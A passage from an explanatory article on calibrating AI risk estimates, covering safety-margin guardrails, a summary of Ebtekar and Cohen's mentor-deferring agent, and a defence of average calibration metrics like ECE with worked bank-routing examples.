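| 40 times | 0.05% | 2 | 1,971 | 42,000 |
| 400 times | 0.005% | 0 | 9,969 | 200,000 |

The fourfold margin prevents 16 more harms than no margin but adds 384 false alarms. The fortyfold margin prevents only three more harms and adds about 1,500 more false alarms. If each harm counted as a loss of 100,000 units, blocking everything would give the lowest total loss in the table.

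An operator who had these figures could correct the probabilities. A margin is meant to cover errors that nobody has measured, so its size is partly a guess. If no stated risk is more than k times too low, the margin ensures that the guardrail blocks every action with a true risk above 2%, including novel ones. But no test can establish that condition for novel questions. The highest risk among all plausible theories, described in the previous section, is also a kind of margin, but it relies on assumptions about the theories instead of a guess about k.

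Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, build a margin into an agent's expectations. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows for a huge loss, −L. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from a novel action and much to lose. It hands control to a trusted mentor whenever the value it expects falls to −1 or below. If an action leads to a lasting reward of 1 or, with probability q, to a lasting loss of −L, this happens when

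(1 − q) − qL ≤ −1, or q ≥ 2/(L + 1).

With L = 99, the agent defers at a 2% risk of disaster, and with L = 999 at 0.2%.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor while consulting mentors less and less often. They also prove that the agent will not cause an unprecedented event with a simple enough description before a mentor does. This second result applies directly to novel events, so a good average on familiar cases cannot hide a failure. However, it applies to an idealised agent that no computer could run exactly, and it makes the agent safe only if the mentors are. A larger L also weakens the guarantee on how quickly the agent catches up with its mentors.

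### The case for keeping average metrics

A bad calibration score is strong evidence against a model, even though a good one reveals little about rare questions. Rare classes add so little to the ECE that a high value means errors are common. Before fine-tuning, the smaller model tested by Saeed and colleagues had an ECE of 0.47 on the bank requests and 0.58 on the financial news, with 500 questions in each set. These errors are too large to be due to chance, so a developer could reject the model for these tasks without studying any rare class. The score also helped to measure progress after fine-tuning and temperature scaling, which reduced the model's average ECE on the shifted sets from 0.289 to 0.087.

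When decisions are frequent and the stakes are small, the user cares about the average. Suppose a bank automatically routes 100,000 customer requests a day, and each mistake costs $5. If the model's average confidence is 95% but its accuracy is 85%, the bank will expect to lose $25,000 a day and actually lose $75,000. An ordinary test would reveal the problem, because the ECE would be at least 0.10. Mistakes on a class that makes up one request in 10,000 could cost at most $50 a day, which the bank could reasonably ignore.

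Several of the alternatives also depend on ordinary calibration. Second-order calibration is ordinary calibration on pairs of answers, and evaluators set abstention thresholds from error rates in test data. A margin for unknown error starts from the stated probability, so a fourfold margin would offer little protection if the model's estimates were routinely a hundred times too low.
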